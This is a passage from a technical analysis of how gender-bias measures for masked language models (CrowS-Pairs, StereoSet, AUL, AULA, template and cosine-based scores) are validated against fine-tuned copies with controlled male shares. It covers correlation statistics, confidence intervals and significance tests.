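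The final percentage measures a preference for stereotypes, while the male share sets a preference for men. How the male share affects the percentage depends on whether the stereotypical sentences are about women or men. Some are about women, such as "Women are always too sensitive about things", and others are about men, such as "He addressed the shareholders as the CEO of the company". Let *q* be the share of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence is about women.

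A model that always prefers the female sentence picks the stereotypical one exactly when it names a woman, so its score is *q*. A model that always prefers the male sentence scores 1 − *q*. Moving from complete female skew to complete male skew therefore changes the score by 1 − 2*q*:

| *q* | Always prefers female sentences | Always prefers male sentences | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30 | 70 | +40 |
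| 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| 0.855 | 85.5 | 14.5 | −71 |

The score rises with the male share only if *q* is below 0.5. If *q* is above 0.5, even a measure that works perfectly correlates negatively with *r*. At *q* = 0.5 the score doesn't change, and both of these extremely skewed models get 50, the supposedly ideal score. In *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023) raise a similar objection to treating 50 as unbiased, because they doubt that a model should count as unbiased if it is misogynistic half the time and misandristic the other half.

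Copies in the middle of the series are less one-sided, so their stereotypes can affect the result. Suppose that a stereotype multiplies the odds of the stereotypical gender by three and that the model's general odds of "he" against "she" equal those in the training text. At *r* = 0.5 the general odds are even, so the stereotypical sentence is more probable in every pair and the score is 100. At *r* = 0.9 the general odds are nine to one in favour of "he". The stereotype lowers them to three to one for a nurse and raises them to 27 to one for an engineer. The male sentence is therefore more probable in every pair, and the score is 1 − *q*.

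In this simplified case the score, as a percentage, is *q* when *r* is below 0.25, 100 when it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and 1 − *q* when it is above 0.75. With *q* = 0.6, the values along the series are 60, 100 and 40. Real stereotypes vary in strength, so the steps would be smoother, but the score would still rise and then fall. The model's stereotype is equally strong in every copy, and only the skew changes. A correlation coefficient would describe this pattern badly, because it measures how consistently a score rises or falls across the whole series.

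Splitting the pairs by the gender of the stereotypical sentence would make the pattern easier to interpret. As the male share rises, the stereotypical sentence should score higher than its counterpart less often when it names a woman and more often when it names a man. If the percentages for both groups change in these directions, the measure is detecting the lean, even when the combined percentage stays the same.

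### The value of *q* in CrowS-Pairs

In the dataset's documentation, Nangia and colleagues explain how to find *q*. One sentence in each pair is about a historically disadvantaged group. The label "stereo" means that this sentence is the more stereotypical of the two, while "antistereo" means that it violates a stereotype, so the sentence about the advantaged group is more stereotypical. If women are the disadvantaged group, *q* is the share of gender pairs labeled "stereo".

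Nangia and colleagues report the split only for all nine kinds of bias combined, where 1,290 of the 1,508 pairs are "stereo", a share of 0.855 (last row of the table above). The share may differ for the 262 gender pairs, but the data file labels each pair, so an experimenter can calculate *q* before running the test.

However, some labels are wrong. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, had an expert review the gender pairs from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs and found that the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences were often swapped, especially in CrowS-Pairs. Correcting such a label changes *q* and can turn a win into a loss.

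Kaneko and colleagues name CrowS-Pairs as their dataset but don't specify whether they used only the gender pairs, which make up 17% of its 1,508 pairs. If they used all 1,508, a complete reversal of skew would lower the overall score by only about 12 points, even with *q* at 0.855, assuming that results on the pairs about race, religion and other subjects didn't change.

The direction of the score is also uncertain. Their appendix defines it as the share of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence scores higher, as in the derivation above, and mentions no step that converts this share into a preference for men. The published correlations with *r* are all positive, which would require *q* below 0.5, an unreported change of direction, or some other influence on the scores.

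An experimenter could instead report the percentage of pairs in which the model scores the male sentence higher, whichever sentence is stereotypical. For every value of *q*, this percentage would rise from 0 in the fully female-skewed model to 100 in the fully male-skewed model. It would be a reasonable measure of skew, but it would differ from the measure that Nadeem, Nangia and their colleagues proposed.

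Some pairs don't fit the division into male and female sentences. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar quote a CrowS-Pairs example in which one sentence mentions "his wife's duty to wash the dishes" and the other "her husband's duty". Both sentences contain a male and a female word, and the controlled corpora exclude all such sentences. Other pairs use "women" and "men" or first names, which the word lists omit. The male share can affect the model's scores on these pairs only indirectly, through what the model has learned about related words.

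### How directly the male share affects each score

The StereoSet score should react most directly when the two sentences differ in a gender word. It then compares the probabilities of "she" and "he" in the same gap, which is almost what the pronoun check measures, so it should move towards 1 − *q* as the male share rises.

This prediction depends on using CrowS-Pairs. In StereoSet's own pairs the person stays the same and the description changes, as in "Girls tend to be more ____ than boys" with the options "soft" and "determined". The male share affects the choice between those two words only if it changes what the model associates with girls. Pikuliak and colleagues show that gender has little influence on such choices. They swapped the gender in StereoSet's gender sentences and scored both versions with RoBERTa. The model preferred the stereotypical word in 71% of the original sentences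 and 64% of the swapped ones, and the two versions' scores correlated at 0.95. Word frequency explained some of the preference, since the model tended to favor the more common word (correlation 0.41). The StereoSet score should therefore barely respond to *r* on these pairs.

The CrowS-Pairs score is designed to leave out the frequency of the gender word, so it should be much less responsive. It compares the probability of "nurse" after "She is a" with its probability after "He is a". The male sentences in every mixture come from the same male set, and only their number changes. Among sentences with "he", nurses are therefore about as common at *r* = 0.1 as at *r* = 0.9. If both copies of the model had learned their text perfectly, they would give "nurse" the same probability after "He is a", and their CrowS-Pairs scores would be the same.

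This resembles the cancellation in the template-based score because, by Bayes' rule, P(nurse | she) ÷ P(nurse) = P(she | nurse) ÷ P(she). Dividing by the prior probability of "she" and making "she" a given therefore both remove the effect of that prior. With the invented numbers for "nurse" and the priors from the programmer example, 0.6 for "he" and 0.3 for "she", the template-based score is log (0.30 ÷ 0.60) − log (0.60 ÷ 0.30), or −1.39. The CrowS-Pairs scores of the two nurse sentences also differ by 1.39. Real masked models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, because they learn each prediction separately, so the two measures will agree less closely in practice.

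The CrowS-Pairs score may still respond somewhat to *r* in actual copies, because they learn from a limited amount of text. At *r* = 0.1 a copy trains on 200,000 male sentences, and at *r* = 0.9 on 1.8 million. Training on more male sentences probably makes a copy better at predicting the other words in them. It would then rate the male sentence as more likely in more pairs, and the score would again move towards 1 − *q*, even if the copy had learned nothing new about which occupations men have.

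Control pairs suggest that the CrowS-Pairs score picks up differences between gender words that have nothing to do with stereotypes. Pikuliak and colleagues changed the meaning of CrowS-Pairs sentences, for example by turning "Women/Men are really weak" into "Women/Men are really strong". A model that relied on the stereotype should prefer "women" in the original but not in the altered version. Yet the scores of the original and altered pairs had a correlation of 0.76. When they negated the sentences instead, the correlation was 0.87.

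They propose a score that takes how much the model prefers the stereotypical word to its opposite in a sentence about women (the original) and subtracts the same preference in a sentence about men (the control). This is sensible for detecting stereotypes, but any preference that applies equally to both genders cancels out, as in the template-based score. The score should therefore stay about level when only the male share changes.

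AUL scores both the gender word and the shared words, with nothing hidden. A copy with a high male share should reproduce "he" somewhat more confidently than "she", which pushes the score towards 1 − *q*. The formula doesn't determine the size of this effect, which could be small because a visible "she" is strong evidence for "she" in any copy. But AUL scores within a pair can be very close, so even a small shift in confidence could change which sentence scores higher in many pairs. AULA should move in the same direction, by an amount that also depends on the attention to the gender word. AULA is the hardest of the five measures to predict because fine-tuning can also change the attention weights.

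### Word frequency as noise and as signal

Nangia and colleagues conditioned on the gender word to control for word frequency. A name like "John" may be more probable than "Shaniqua" only because it occurs more often in the training text, and this difference would count as bias in the StereoSet score.

Kaneko and Bollegala proposed AUL to avoid two problems that they think remain in the CrowS-Pairs score. Hiding a word removes information the model needs for an accurate prediction. The visible words also change with every prediction and may carry biases of their own.

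Their evidence includes how often the model predicts the correct word under each measure. On StereoSet's sentences, BERT's most probable prediction was correct only 2.20% of the time under the StereoSet score, compared with 92.16% under AUL. On CrowS-Pairs, accuracy was 62.98% under the CrowS-Pairs score and 82.76% under AUL. They argue that likelihoods are unreliable when the model is so often wrong.

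AUL shows the model the words it has to predict, so the contrast is less striking than it looks. A masked sentence such as "The chess player was ____" also has many good completions, so low accuracy doesn't mean that the model's probabilities are poor. To check that AUL involves more than copying, Kaneko and Bollegala shuffled the words of each sentence. BERT's accuracy fell from 82.76% to 69.63% on CrowS-Pairs and from 92.16% to 62.30% on StereoSet. Context clearly matters, although BERT kept most of its accuracy on the shuffled sentences.

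Kaneko and Bollegala also tested the influence of word frequency. In a corpus of Wikipedia and BookCorpus text, the most common gender words from CrowS-Pairs are "he" and "his", followed by "her" and "she". For all nine kinds of bias, words for advantaged groups ranked higher in frequency on average than words for disadvantaged ones. Kaneko and Bollegala then masked every word in the CrowS-Pairs sentences, which left the model no content to base its scores on. RoBERTa still scored the stereotypical sentence higher in 65.14% of the pairs where that sentence named the advantaged group, and in 37.05% of the pairs where it named the disadvantaged group.

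These results show the effect of *q* in an ordinary model. Weighted by the 218 and 1,290 pairs in the two groups, they give an overall score of about 41. RoBERTa's input contained no stereotypes, so this score doesn't suggest that the model leans against them, although a 41 normally would. RoBERTa mostly gave higher probability to the more common group words, which are in the less stereotypical sentence in most pairs.

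Under AUL, the gap between the two groups of pairs shrank from 28.09 to 12.88 points for RoBERTa, from 6.77 to 3.95 for BERT and from 9.70 to 2.10 for ALBERT. This suggests that AUL depends less on word frequency than a score computed from fully hidden sentences. The result is weaker evidence against the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores, because they hide only some of the words and were not part of that comparison.

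The controlled corpora vary the same kind of frequency that AUL is meant to discount. Kaneko and Bollegala treat a preference for common words as noise in a bias measure, but Kaneko and colleagues make male words more common and treat the resulting preference as the bias to detect. A measure that ignored frequency completely would score every copy nearly the same and fail their test. The StereoSet score, which frequency affects most directly, should have an advantage when *q* is far from 0.5. AULA nevertheless had the highest correlations with *r*, so it either still responds to frequency or detects other differences between the copies, such as the topics of their training text.

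## How measures are scored against the known proportions, and the results

Kaneko and colleagues grade a bias measure by applying it to each of the eleven controlled models and computing the correlation between the resulting bias scores and the models' values of *r*. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise perfectly with the male share, 0 means that they show no consistent trend, and −1 means that they fall perfectly as the male share rises.

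### Pearson and rank correlation

Pearson's correlation measures how closely a set of points fits a straight line. If *x* stands for the male shares, *y* for the scores, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, the formula is:

Pearson = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and applies Pearson's correlation formula to the ranks, so it uses only the order of the values. It equals 1 whenever every increase in the male share raises the score, even if some rises are tiny and others large.

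The two can disagree about which measure is better, as in this invented series of five copies:

| Male share *r* | Score on measure A | Score on measure B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 42 |
| 0.25 | 51 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 53 | 61 |
| 1 | 70 | 60 |
| Pearson correlation with *r* | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Spearman correlation with *r* | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Measure A puts all five copies in the right order, but the jump at the end keeps the points off a straight line. Measure B separates the two most male copies from the other three but reverses the order within both groups, ranking the copies 3, 2, 1, 5 and 4 instead of 1 to 5. The squared differences between these ranks sum to 10, so B's Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 10 ÷ (5 × 24), or 0.50. This is much lower than A's, which is 1, although B's Pearson correlation is slightly higher.

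It is unclear whether Kaneko and colleagues used Pearson's or Spearman's correlation. They call their coefficient "Pearson's rank correlation coefficient", although Pearson's correlation doesn't use ranks, and they label the results table as Pearson. That label is probably right, because the first author's group uses "rank correlation" loosely elsewhere. *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages* (Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues, 2022) lists both Spearman and Pearson as rank correlations. It compares a new bias score with an established one across eleven masked models and reports correlations of 0.41 by Spearman and 0.63 by Pearson, with only the Pearson result marked as statistically significant. The choice of coefficient can therefore change the conclusion with real models too.

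The published values could be Pearson or Spearman correlations, but they rule out Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of copies in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. One published value is 0.14. Eleven copies form 55 pairs, so without ties Kendall's correlation can be 0.13 or 0.16 but not 0.14.

### The published correlations

The table gives the correlation with *r* for each measure, model and source of training text. The "human" columns give the AUC from the older check against the CrowS-Pairs annotators.

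| Measure | BERT, news | ALBERT, news | BERT, books | ALBERT, books | BERT, human | ALBERT, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AULA | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| AUL | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| CrowS-Pairs score | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| StereoSet score | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Template-based score | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.14 | – | – |

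All twenty correlations are positive, and AULA has the highest correlation in every series. However, *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality* (2024), another retraining study, favours its own measures.

Most of the correlations are low, given how much the copies differ. A measure that put ten copies in perfect order at equal intervals but gave the all-male copy the lowest score would still have a correlation of 0.50 by either formula, and no measure reached that on BERT.

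Weak fine-tuning can't explain the low values for the news-trained copies. In the pronoun check, the average probability of "he" rises along the series, so its correlation with *r* must be high, and its rank correlation close to 1. This simple average would score higher on this test than all five published measures. The measures either respond weakly to the differences in the copies' lean towards "he", respond in a way that a correlation describes badly, or add a lot of noise.

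The correlations are higher for news than for books in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other. BERT had already trained on BookCorpus, so further training on it may have changed the model less. Without pronoun probabilities for the book-trained copies, it is hard to know whether the measures did worse on them or the copies differed less from one another.

### Agreement with the human annotators

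Kaneko and colleagues present the human results as support for their method. They call the two sets of results comparable in the abstract, but warn in a footnote that the sizes of the numbers can't be compared.

A useless measure gets an AUC of 0.5 but a correlation of 0, so the StereoSet score's AUC of 0.45 on BERT is slightly worse than guessing, while its correlation of 0.22 is above chance level. Converting the AUC with 2 × AUC − 1 would move chance level to 0 and turn AULA's 0.71 on BERT into 0.42, exactly its correlation in the news series. The match is a coincidence, because the AUC describes how well a measure separates sentence pairs within one model, while the correlation describes whether its scores rise across eleven models.

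If the human values come from the original annotator study, the two checks use different versions of BERT and ALBERT. In that study, Kaneko and Bollegala tested a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters and the large version of ALBERT. The controlled copies come from a version of BERT that ignores capitals and the base version of ALBERT.

Kaneko and colleagues correctly say that the two methods rank the measures in almost the same order. On BERT, the order is AULA, AUL, CrowS-Pairs, then StereoSet for the annotators and for both the news and book series. On ALBERT, the annotators put StereoSet ahead of CrowS-Pairs, but the order is reversed in the news series, and the two tie at 0.22 in the book series.

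Four measures can be ranked in 24 orders, so a random order would match the annotators' one time in 24, or about 4%. Four of the 24 orders differ from the annotators' on at most one pair, so a result at least as close as ALBERT's would occur by chance one time in six. If the two models were independent tests, the probability of both results arising by chance would be 1/24 × 1/6, or about 0.7%.

The two results are not independent, since both involve the same measures and the same kind of test sentences. AUL and AULA differ only in their attention weights, so they are likely to rank next to each other. Only 12 orders place them together, which raises the chance of a match on BERT to about 8%. On ALBERT, the measures also differ little in the human evaluation, with all four AUCs between 0.48 and 0.57. The agreement is some evidence that the two methods detect a common quality in the measures,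 but that quality could be as general as producing less noisy scores.

The new method also depends on human work, although it is described as needing no human-annotated examples. It doesn't need the annotators' votes, but four of the five measures still need the sentence pairs that crowdworkers wrote. Its clearest practical advantage is that it can grade the template-based score, which the annotator check cannot.

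### How much eleven models can show

Kaneko and colleagues give no margins of error, but the correlations and the number of copies are enough to estimate them. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, describe the standard method, the Fisher transformation. It converts a correlation *c* into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution:

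*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)]

The 95% interval for *z* extends 1.96 ÷ √(*n* − 3) to either side, where *n* is the number of models. The reverse transformation turns the ends of the interval back into correlations. For AULA's correlation of 0.42, *z* is 0.448. With eleven models, the margin is 1.96 ÷ √8, or 0.693, so the interval for *z* runs from −0.245 to 1.141, which corresponds to correlations from −0.24 to 0.81.

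The other measures have similarly wide intervals in the same series, BERT on news:

| Measure | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Template-based score | 0.14 | −0.50 to 0.68 |
| StereoSet score | 0.22 | −0.44 to 0.72 |
| CrowS-Pairs score | 0.30 | −0.37 to 0.76 |
| AUL | 0.37 | −0.30 to 0.79 |
| AULA | 0.42 | −0.24 to 0.81 |

All five intervals include zero. With eleven models, a correlation must reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Of the twenty correlations, only AULA's for ALBERT on news reaches 0.60, and its unrounded value could be just above or below the threshold. These figures assume Pearson's correlation; the intervals for Spearman's would be slightly wider (−0.27 to 0.82 for AULA).

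The formula is only a rough guide. It treats the models as a random sample with normally distributed values, but an experimenter chooses the male shares at fixed steps. Deutsch and colleagues tested the formula on measures of summary quality by computing an interval from half of their data and checking whether it contained the correlation in the other half. When they compared whole summarization systems, the 95% intervals contained it only 72% to 87% of the time. They recommend bootstrapping instead, recomputing the correlation many times on random resamples of both the systems and the test documents. Even with bootstrapping, the interval for ROUGE-2, a common measure, ran from −0.09 to 0.84 on a dataset with 16 systems. Wide intervals are therefore a common problem in this kind of meta-evaluation (the evaluation of a measure), and eleven copies are an even smaller sample than those 16 systems.

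The same transformation shows how many models a study needs. The usual target is 80% power, an 80% chance of getting a significant result when the correlation is real:

| True correlation | Models needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.6 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 10 |

Eleven models are enough to reliably detect a true correlation above about 0.76 between a measure and the male share, but the power to detect a true correlation of 0.4 is only about 22%. The design can therefore confirm a very good measure of skew, but it is too small to rank several mediocre ones.

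The four series together give stronger evidence than any one alone. Apart from the one tie, the order of the five measures is the same in all four, which would be very unlikely if the order in each series were independent and random. Averaging AULA's four transformed correlations gives about 0.45, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.68 if the series are independent. The same calculation for the template-based score gives 0.16, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.46. However, all the series use the same word lists, and the two models are trained on the same sources and probably tested on the same sentences. A peculiarity in any of these could affect all the series in the same way, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show. AULA's scores probably rise with the male share, but how strongly is uncertain.

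### Comparing measures on the same copies

Showing that AULA is better than the template-based score requires testing whether their correlations differ from each other. It isn't enough that one correlation is significant and the other is not. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) distinguishes this test from a test of whether a single correlation differs from zero, which is easy to confuse with it.

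Overlapping intervals don't answer the second question either, because all the measures score the same eleven copies. Suppose the copy at *r* = 0.3 learned an unusually strong male lean. This would raise its score on several measures and affect their correlations in similar ways. The difference between two correlations can therefore be more certain than either correlation. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) makes the same point about two systems tested on the same questions. A paired test can find a difference between systems even if their intervals overlap, and may find none if the intervals are separate.

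*Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment* (Graham and Baldwin, 2014) addressed this problem for measures of translation quality by recommending Williams' test, which later researchers adopted. The test uses each measure's correlation with the standard and the correlation between the two measures. Kaneko and colleagues don't report the correlation between the measures, but we can calculate how high it would have to be for the difference to be significant.

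In the BERT news series, the correlation with *r* is 0.42 for AULA and 0.14 for the template-based score. If the two measures' scores had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, Williams' test statistic for this difference would be 0.87, far below the 2.31 required for significance. The scores would need a correlation of about 0.9 with each other for the difference to be significant, which seems unlikely for such different formulas. AUL and AULA are much more similar, but their correlations with *r* are also closer, at 0.37 and 0.42. Even if their scores had a correlation of 0.99 with each other, the test statistic would be only 1.18.

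Williams' test has little statistical power when the correlations are low. Deutsch and colleagues applied it to 231 comparisons between translation measures whose correlations with human judgements averaged about 0.9, and 81 of the differences were significant. When they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, only 3 were significant.

They recommend a permutation test, which could be adapted to controlled models. A researcher would first put the two measures' scores on a common scale, then toss a coin for each copy to decide whether to swap its two scores, and recompute the difference between the correlations. If the measures are equally good, swapping shouldn't matter, so the observed difference should be typical of the differences after swapping. Eleven copies allow 2¹¹ = 2,048 patterns of swaps, few enough for a computer to try them all. The test needs each measure's eleven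 scores, not just the correlations.

### What repeated runs would add

Repeating the fine-tuning with new random seeds and new sentence samples is a more informative way to get more models than using finer steps of *r*. The pronoun check suggests that, with finer steps, neighbouring copies near the two ends would hardly differ. Five runs at each of the eleven male shares would give 55 models.

Repeating the training runs would also show why the correlations are low. If AULA's scores rise in a straight line and the correlation is only 0.42 because of random differences between runs, averaging five runs at each male share would cut the variance of this noise to a fifth and raise the expected correlation to about 0.72. More training runs would then be needed. If instead the scores rise in the first half of the series and fall in the second, averaging would smooth the curve without raising the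 correlation, and a different standard of comparison would be needed.

Random differences can be large. Hossain and colleagues repeated the same training five times and got noticeably different bias scores. For older word vectors, Du et al. (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, require a reliable measure to be consistent across random seeds, scoring rules, and the words it uses.

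Repeated measurements can also show that a ranking is unreliable. *Metrology for AI* (2019) re-examined a popular test that scores systems on how well their judgments of the similarity between two words agree with the average human rating. The test data contain thirteen ratings for each word pair, and the paper used them to compute a separate correlation for each rater. The average correlations put four systems in the same order as the published scores, but none of the six differences between systems was statistically significant (*p*-values ranged from 0.19 to 0.72). The ranking of AUL and AULA may be similarly unreliable, as their correlations differ by 0.02 to 0.06 in the four series.

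### Why the template-based score came last

The template-based score has the lowest correlation in all four series, and Kaneko and colleagues conclude that it is not an accurate measure of gender bias. They say this agrees with earlier evidence against templates, citing *Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022). That paper compares the StereoSet score, the CrowS-Pairs score and AULA with application tests but leaves out the template-based score, so it provides little evidence on how that score compares with the others.

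The multilingual study by Kaneko and colleagues has more direct evidence about templates. They scored four Japanese models on simple template sentences, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", and on a human translation of the CrowS-Pairs gender items. A score of 50 is neutral on both. One model scored 88.31 on the templates and 52.67 on the translated sentences, and another scored 82.13 and 56.87. They argue that short artificial sentences exaggerate gender bias compared with natural ones, which is plausible because a template gives the model little context besides the occupation.

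But the result doesn't explain a low correlation with the male share, because if templates exaggerated every model's bias by the same factor, the copies would keep their order and the correlation wouldn't change. The Japanese and Russian experiments also scored the template sentences with AULA's formula, without the correction for the model's prior that defines the template-based score.

A rival explanation is that the score came last because the test favours measures that are sensitive to skew. The correction cancels most of a general lean towards one gender, so even a sound measure of stereotype that used it would produce a correlation near zero.

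Kurita and colleagues have some outside evidence that their score detects a difference between topics. They built a system on BERT that decides whether a pronoun refers to one of two people or to neither, and used the template-based score to rate how male the topics of each text were. The more male the topics, the higher the probability the system gave to a female pronoun referring to neither person. The Spearman correlation was only 0.207, but it was highly significant because there were so many texts (*p* = 4 × 10⁻¹¹), so the score has at least a weak connection with how a system behaves.

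A third possibility is that the correction adds noise. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (2022) reports that dividing by the prior in the same way worked extremely poorly for words such as "Americans", because models give inaccurate probabilities for rare words and dividing by a very small number magnifies the error. The same problem could arise here because, although "he" and "she" are common in ordinary text, "he" is absent from the all-female copy's fine-tuning text and "she" is absent from the all-male copy's.

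Suppose the all-female copy gives "he" a prior of 0.001. If the probability of "he" with "programmer" is 0.004 instead of 0.002, the template-based score rises by ln 2, or 0.69. In a copy with a prior of 0.5, the same 0.002 increase, from 0.500 to 0.502, would change the score by only 0.004. The noise would therefore be greatest in the copies at the ends of the series, which also have the most influence on Pearson's correlation. The two end copies contribute 45% of the squared variation in *r*.

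A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations because it ignores how much the scores change. A template-based score could have a correlation of 0.14 whether it stayed between 0.31 and 0.33 in all eleven copies or ranged from −2 to 2. The narrow range would support the view that the correction works as intended, and the wide range would support Kaneko and colleagues' conclusion that the score is inaccurate. The eleven individual scores would settle much of this dispute, but Kaneko and colleagues published only the correlations. Even a nearly constant score would not prove that the score measures stereotype well, since a measure that detects nothing would also stay constant. Proving that requires copies that differ in stereotype by a known amount.

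## Setting the bias occupation by occupation

Schröder and colleagues at Bielefeld University had already made copies of this kind in 2021. They gave each occupation its own probability of appearing with a male pronoun, so they could control both the stereotypes and the overall gender balance in the training text. They also generated all the sentences from templates, so the topics were the same for both genders.

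### From a probability to a hidden pronoun

The 2021 study uses 258 gender-neutral occupations and 30 templates, such as "____ is a nurse" and "the nurse enjoyed ____ lunch". If nurses are assigned a male probability of 0.6, a program fills each of the 30 nurse sentences with "he" or "his" with a probability of 0.6 and "she" or "her" otherwise. On average this gives 18 male sentences and 12 female ones, but one draw might give 20 and 10, a male share of 0.67. The researchers therefore judged the models' word scores against the actual shares in the text rather than the planned probabilities.

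The occupations together give about 7,700 sentences, of which the researchers kept 30% for validation. They fine-tuned BERT's base version for five passes and hid only the pronouns, whereas ordinary training hides words at random. In "the nurse enjoyed ____ lunch", the occupation is the only clue to gender, so BERT does best by giving "his" a probability close to the male share for nurses.

For the manipulation check, the researchers put each occupation into 20 new templates and averaged the probability of the male pronoun. They compared these averages with the male shares in the training text using R², the square of Pearson's correlation, and kept only models with an R² above 0.7. The pronoun check by Kaneko and colleagues averages over occupations and shows only overall skew, which R² can miss. If a model gave every occupation a male probability 0.1 higher than its share in the text, R²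 would still be 1, because a constant shift doesn't change a correlation.

### Choosing the mean and the spread

Schröder and colleagues drew a probability for each occupation from a normal distribution. The distribution's mean sets the skew of the text, and its standard deviation, or spread, sets the stereotype. The table shows three occupations whose probabilities happen to fall one standard deviation below the mean, at the mean, and one standard deviation above it.

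| Mean | Spread | Plumber | Writer | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Raising the mean makes every occupation more male without changing the gap between plumbers and nurses, while raising the spread widens that gap and keeps the average the same. Nurses lean male here because the draws are random and unrelated to real stereotypes. This randomness helps separate what a copy learned in fine-tuning from what BERT already associated with nurses.

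The researchers used eleven means, from 0.25 to 0.75, and six spreads, from 0.10 to 0.35. For each of the 66 combinations, they drew one set of probabilities and trained five models, each on new sentences generated from that set. They trained 330 models in total, then removed those that failed the check.

In practice, the mean and the spread are not quite independent. With a mean of 0.75 and a spread of 0.35, about a quarter of the draws fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so they can't be probabilities. Clipping them to 0 or 1 would lower the mean to about 0.70, and redrawing them until they fall within the range would lower it to about 0.62. The random choice of pronouns also adds variation. Because each occupation has only 30 sentences, a planned spread of 0.10 around a mean of 0.5 becomes about 0.13 in the text.

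The cut-off probably also removes more weakly stereotyped models than strongly stereotyped ones. Suppose a copy's pronoun probabilities typically differ from the shares in the text by 0.1. If the shares have a spread of 0.3, R² is 0.90 and the copy passes. If they have a spread of 0.13, the same errors give an R² of 0.63 and the copy fails.

### Measures based on vectors

The Bielefeld studies mainly test measures that use a model's internal vectors instead of its word probabilities. A vector is a list of numbers that represents a word or sentence, and words with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine measures this similarity:

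cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (‖*u*‖ × ‖*v*‖)

Here *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Let *A* be a set of male words, *B* the matching set of female words, and *w* an occupation.

- **WEAT (Word Embedding Association Test):** *s*(*w*) = average cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − average cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*. To score whole groups, WEAT takes the average *s* of one group of occupations, subtracts the average of another, and divides by the standard deviation of *s* over both. The result is the effect size.
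- **SEAT (Sentence Encoder Association Test):** the same formulas, applied to the vectors of sentences that contain the words.
- **Direct Bias:** the average of |cos(*w*, *g*)| over all occupations, where *g* is a gender direction. This can be the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", or the first principal component of many such differences, which is the direction in which they vary most. (An optional exponent makes the measure stricter or more lenient.)
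- **RIPA:** *w* · *g*, with *g* scaled to length 1. It resembles Direct Bias but lets longer vectors count for more.
- **MAC (Mean Average Cosine Similarity):** the average of 1 − cos(*w*, *a*) over all the gender words, male and female alike.
- **SAME (Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings):** cos(*w*, *â* − *b̂*), where *â* and *b̂* are the averages of the male and female vectors after scaling each to length 1. The score for a list of occupations is the average of the absolute values.

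Schröder and colleagues proposed SAME in the 2021 study, so they were testing their own measure against competing measures. They added two variants of it. The skew score is the average of the signed word scores, and the stereotype score is their standard deviation.

A toy example with two-dimensional vectors shows how the measures differ. Let "he" be (0.8, 0.6) and "she" be (−0.8, 0.6), so the gender direction is horizontal.

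| Occupation | Vector | WEAT word score | SAME word score | Direct Bias | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| writer | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.96 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

WEAT and SAME separate engineers from nurses. Direct Bias gives them the same score because it drops the sign. MAC also gives them the same score, and would score even the neutral writer as biased if all the gender words were close to the occupations for some other reason.

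The WEAT word score is always the SAME word score multiplied by ‖*â* − *b̂*‖, the distance between the male and female averages, which is 1.6 here. This distance depends on the model, so WEAT word scores from two models are on different scales. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) reports distances of 0.198 for a small version of RoBERTa, 0.568 for the base version of BERT and 5.206 for XLNet. Averages of vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so the XLNet figure must come from unscaled vectors, and perhaps the others do too, but the difference in scales follows from the formula and doesn't depend on these figures.

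The WEAT effect size ranges from −2 to 2, but it can fall when bias grows. If two male-leaning occupations both score 0.1 and two female-leaning ones both score −0.1, the effect size is 2. If one male-leaning score then rises to 0.5 and one female-leaning score falls to −0.5, the occupations are more biased, but the effect size drops to 1.66 because the standard deviation grows faster than the difference between the group means. In DistilBERT's vectors, Schröder and colleagues found that one selection of job titles had a lower effect size than a larger selection, even though its male and female groups were easier to tell apart.

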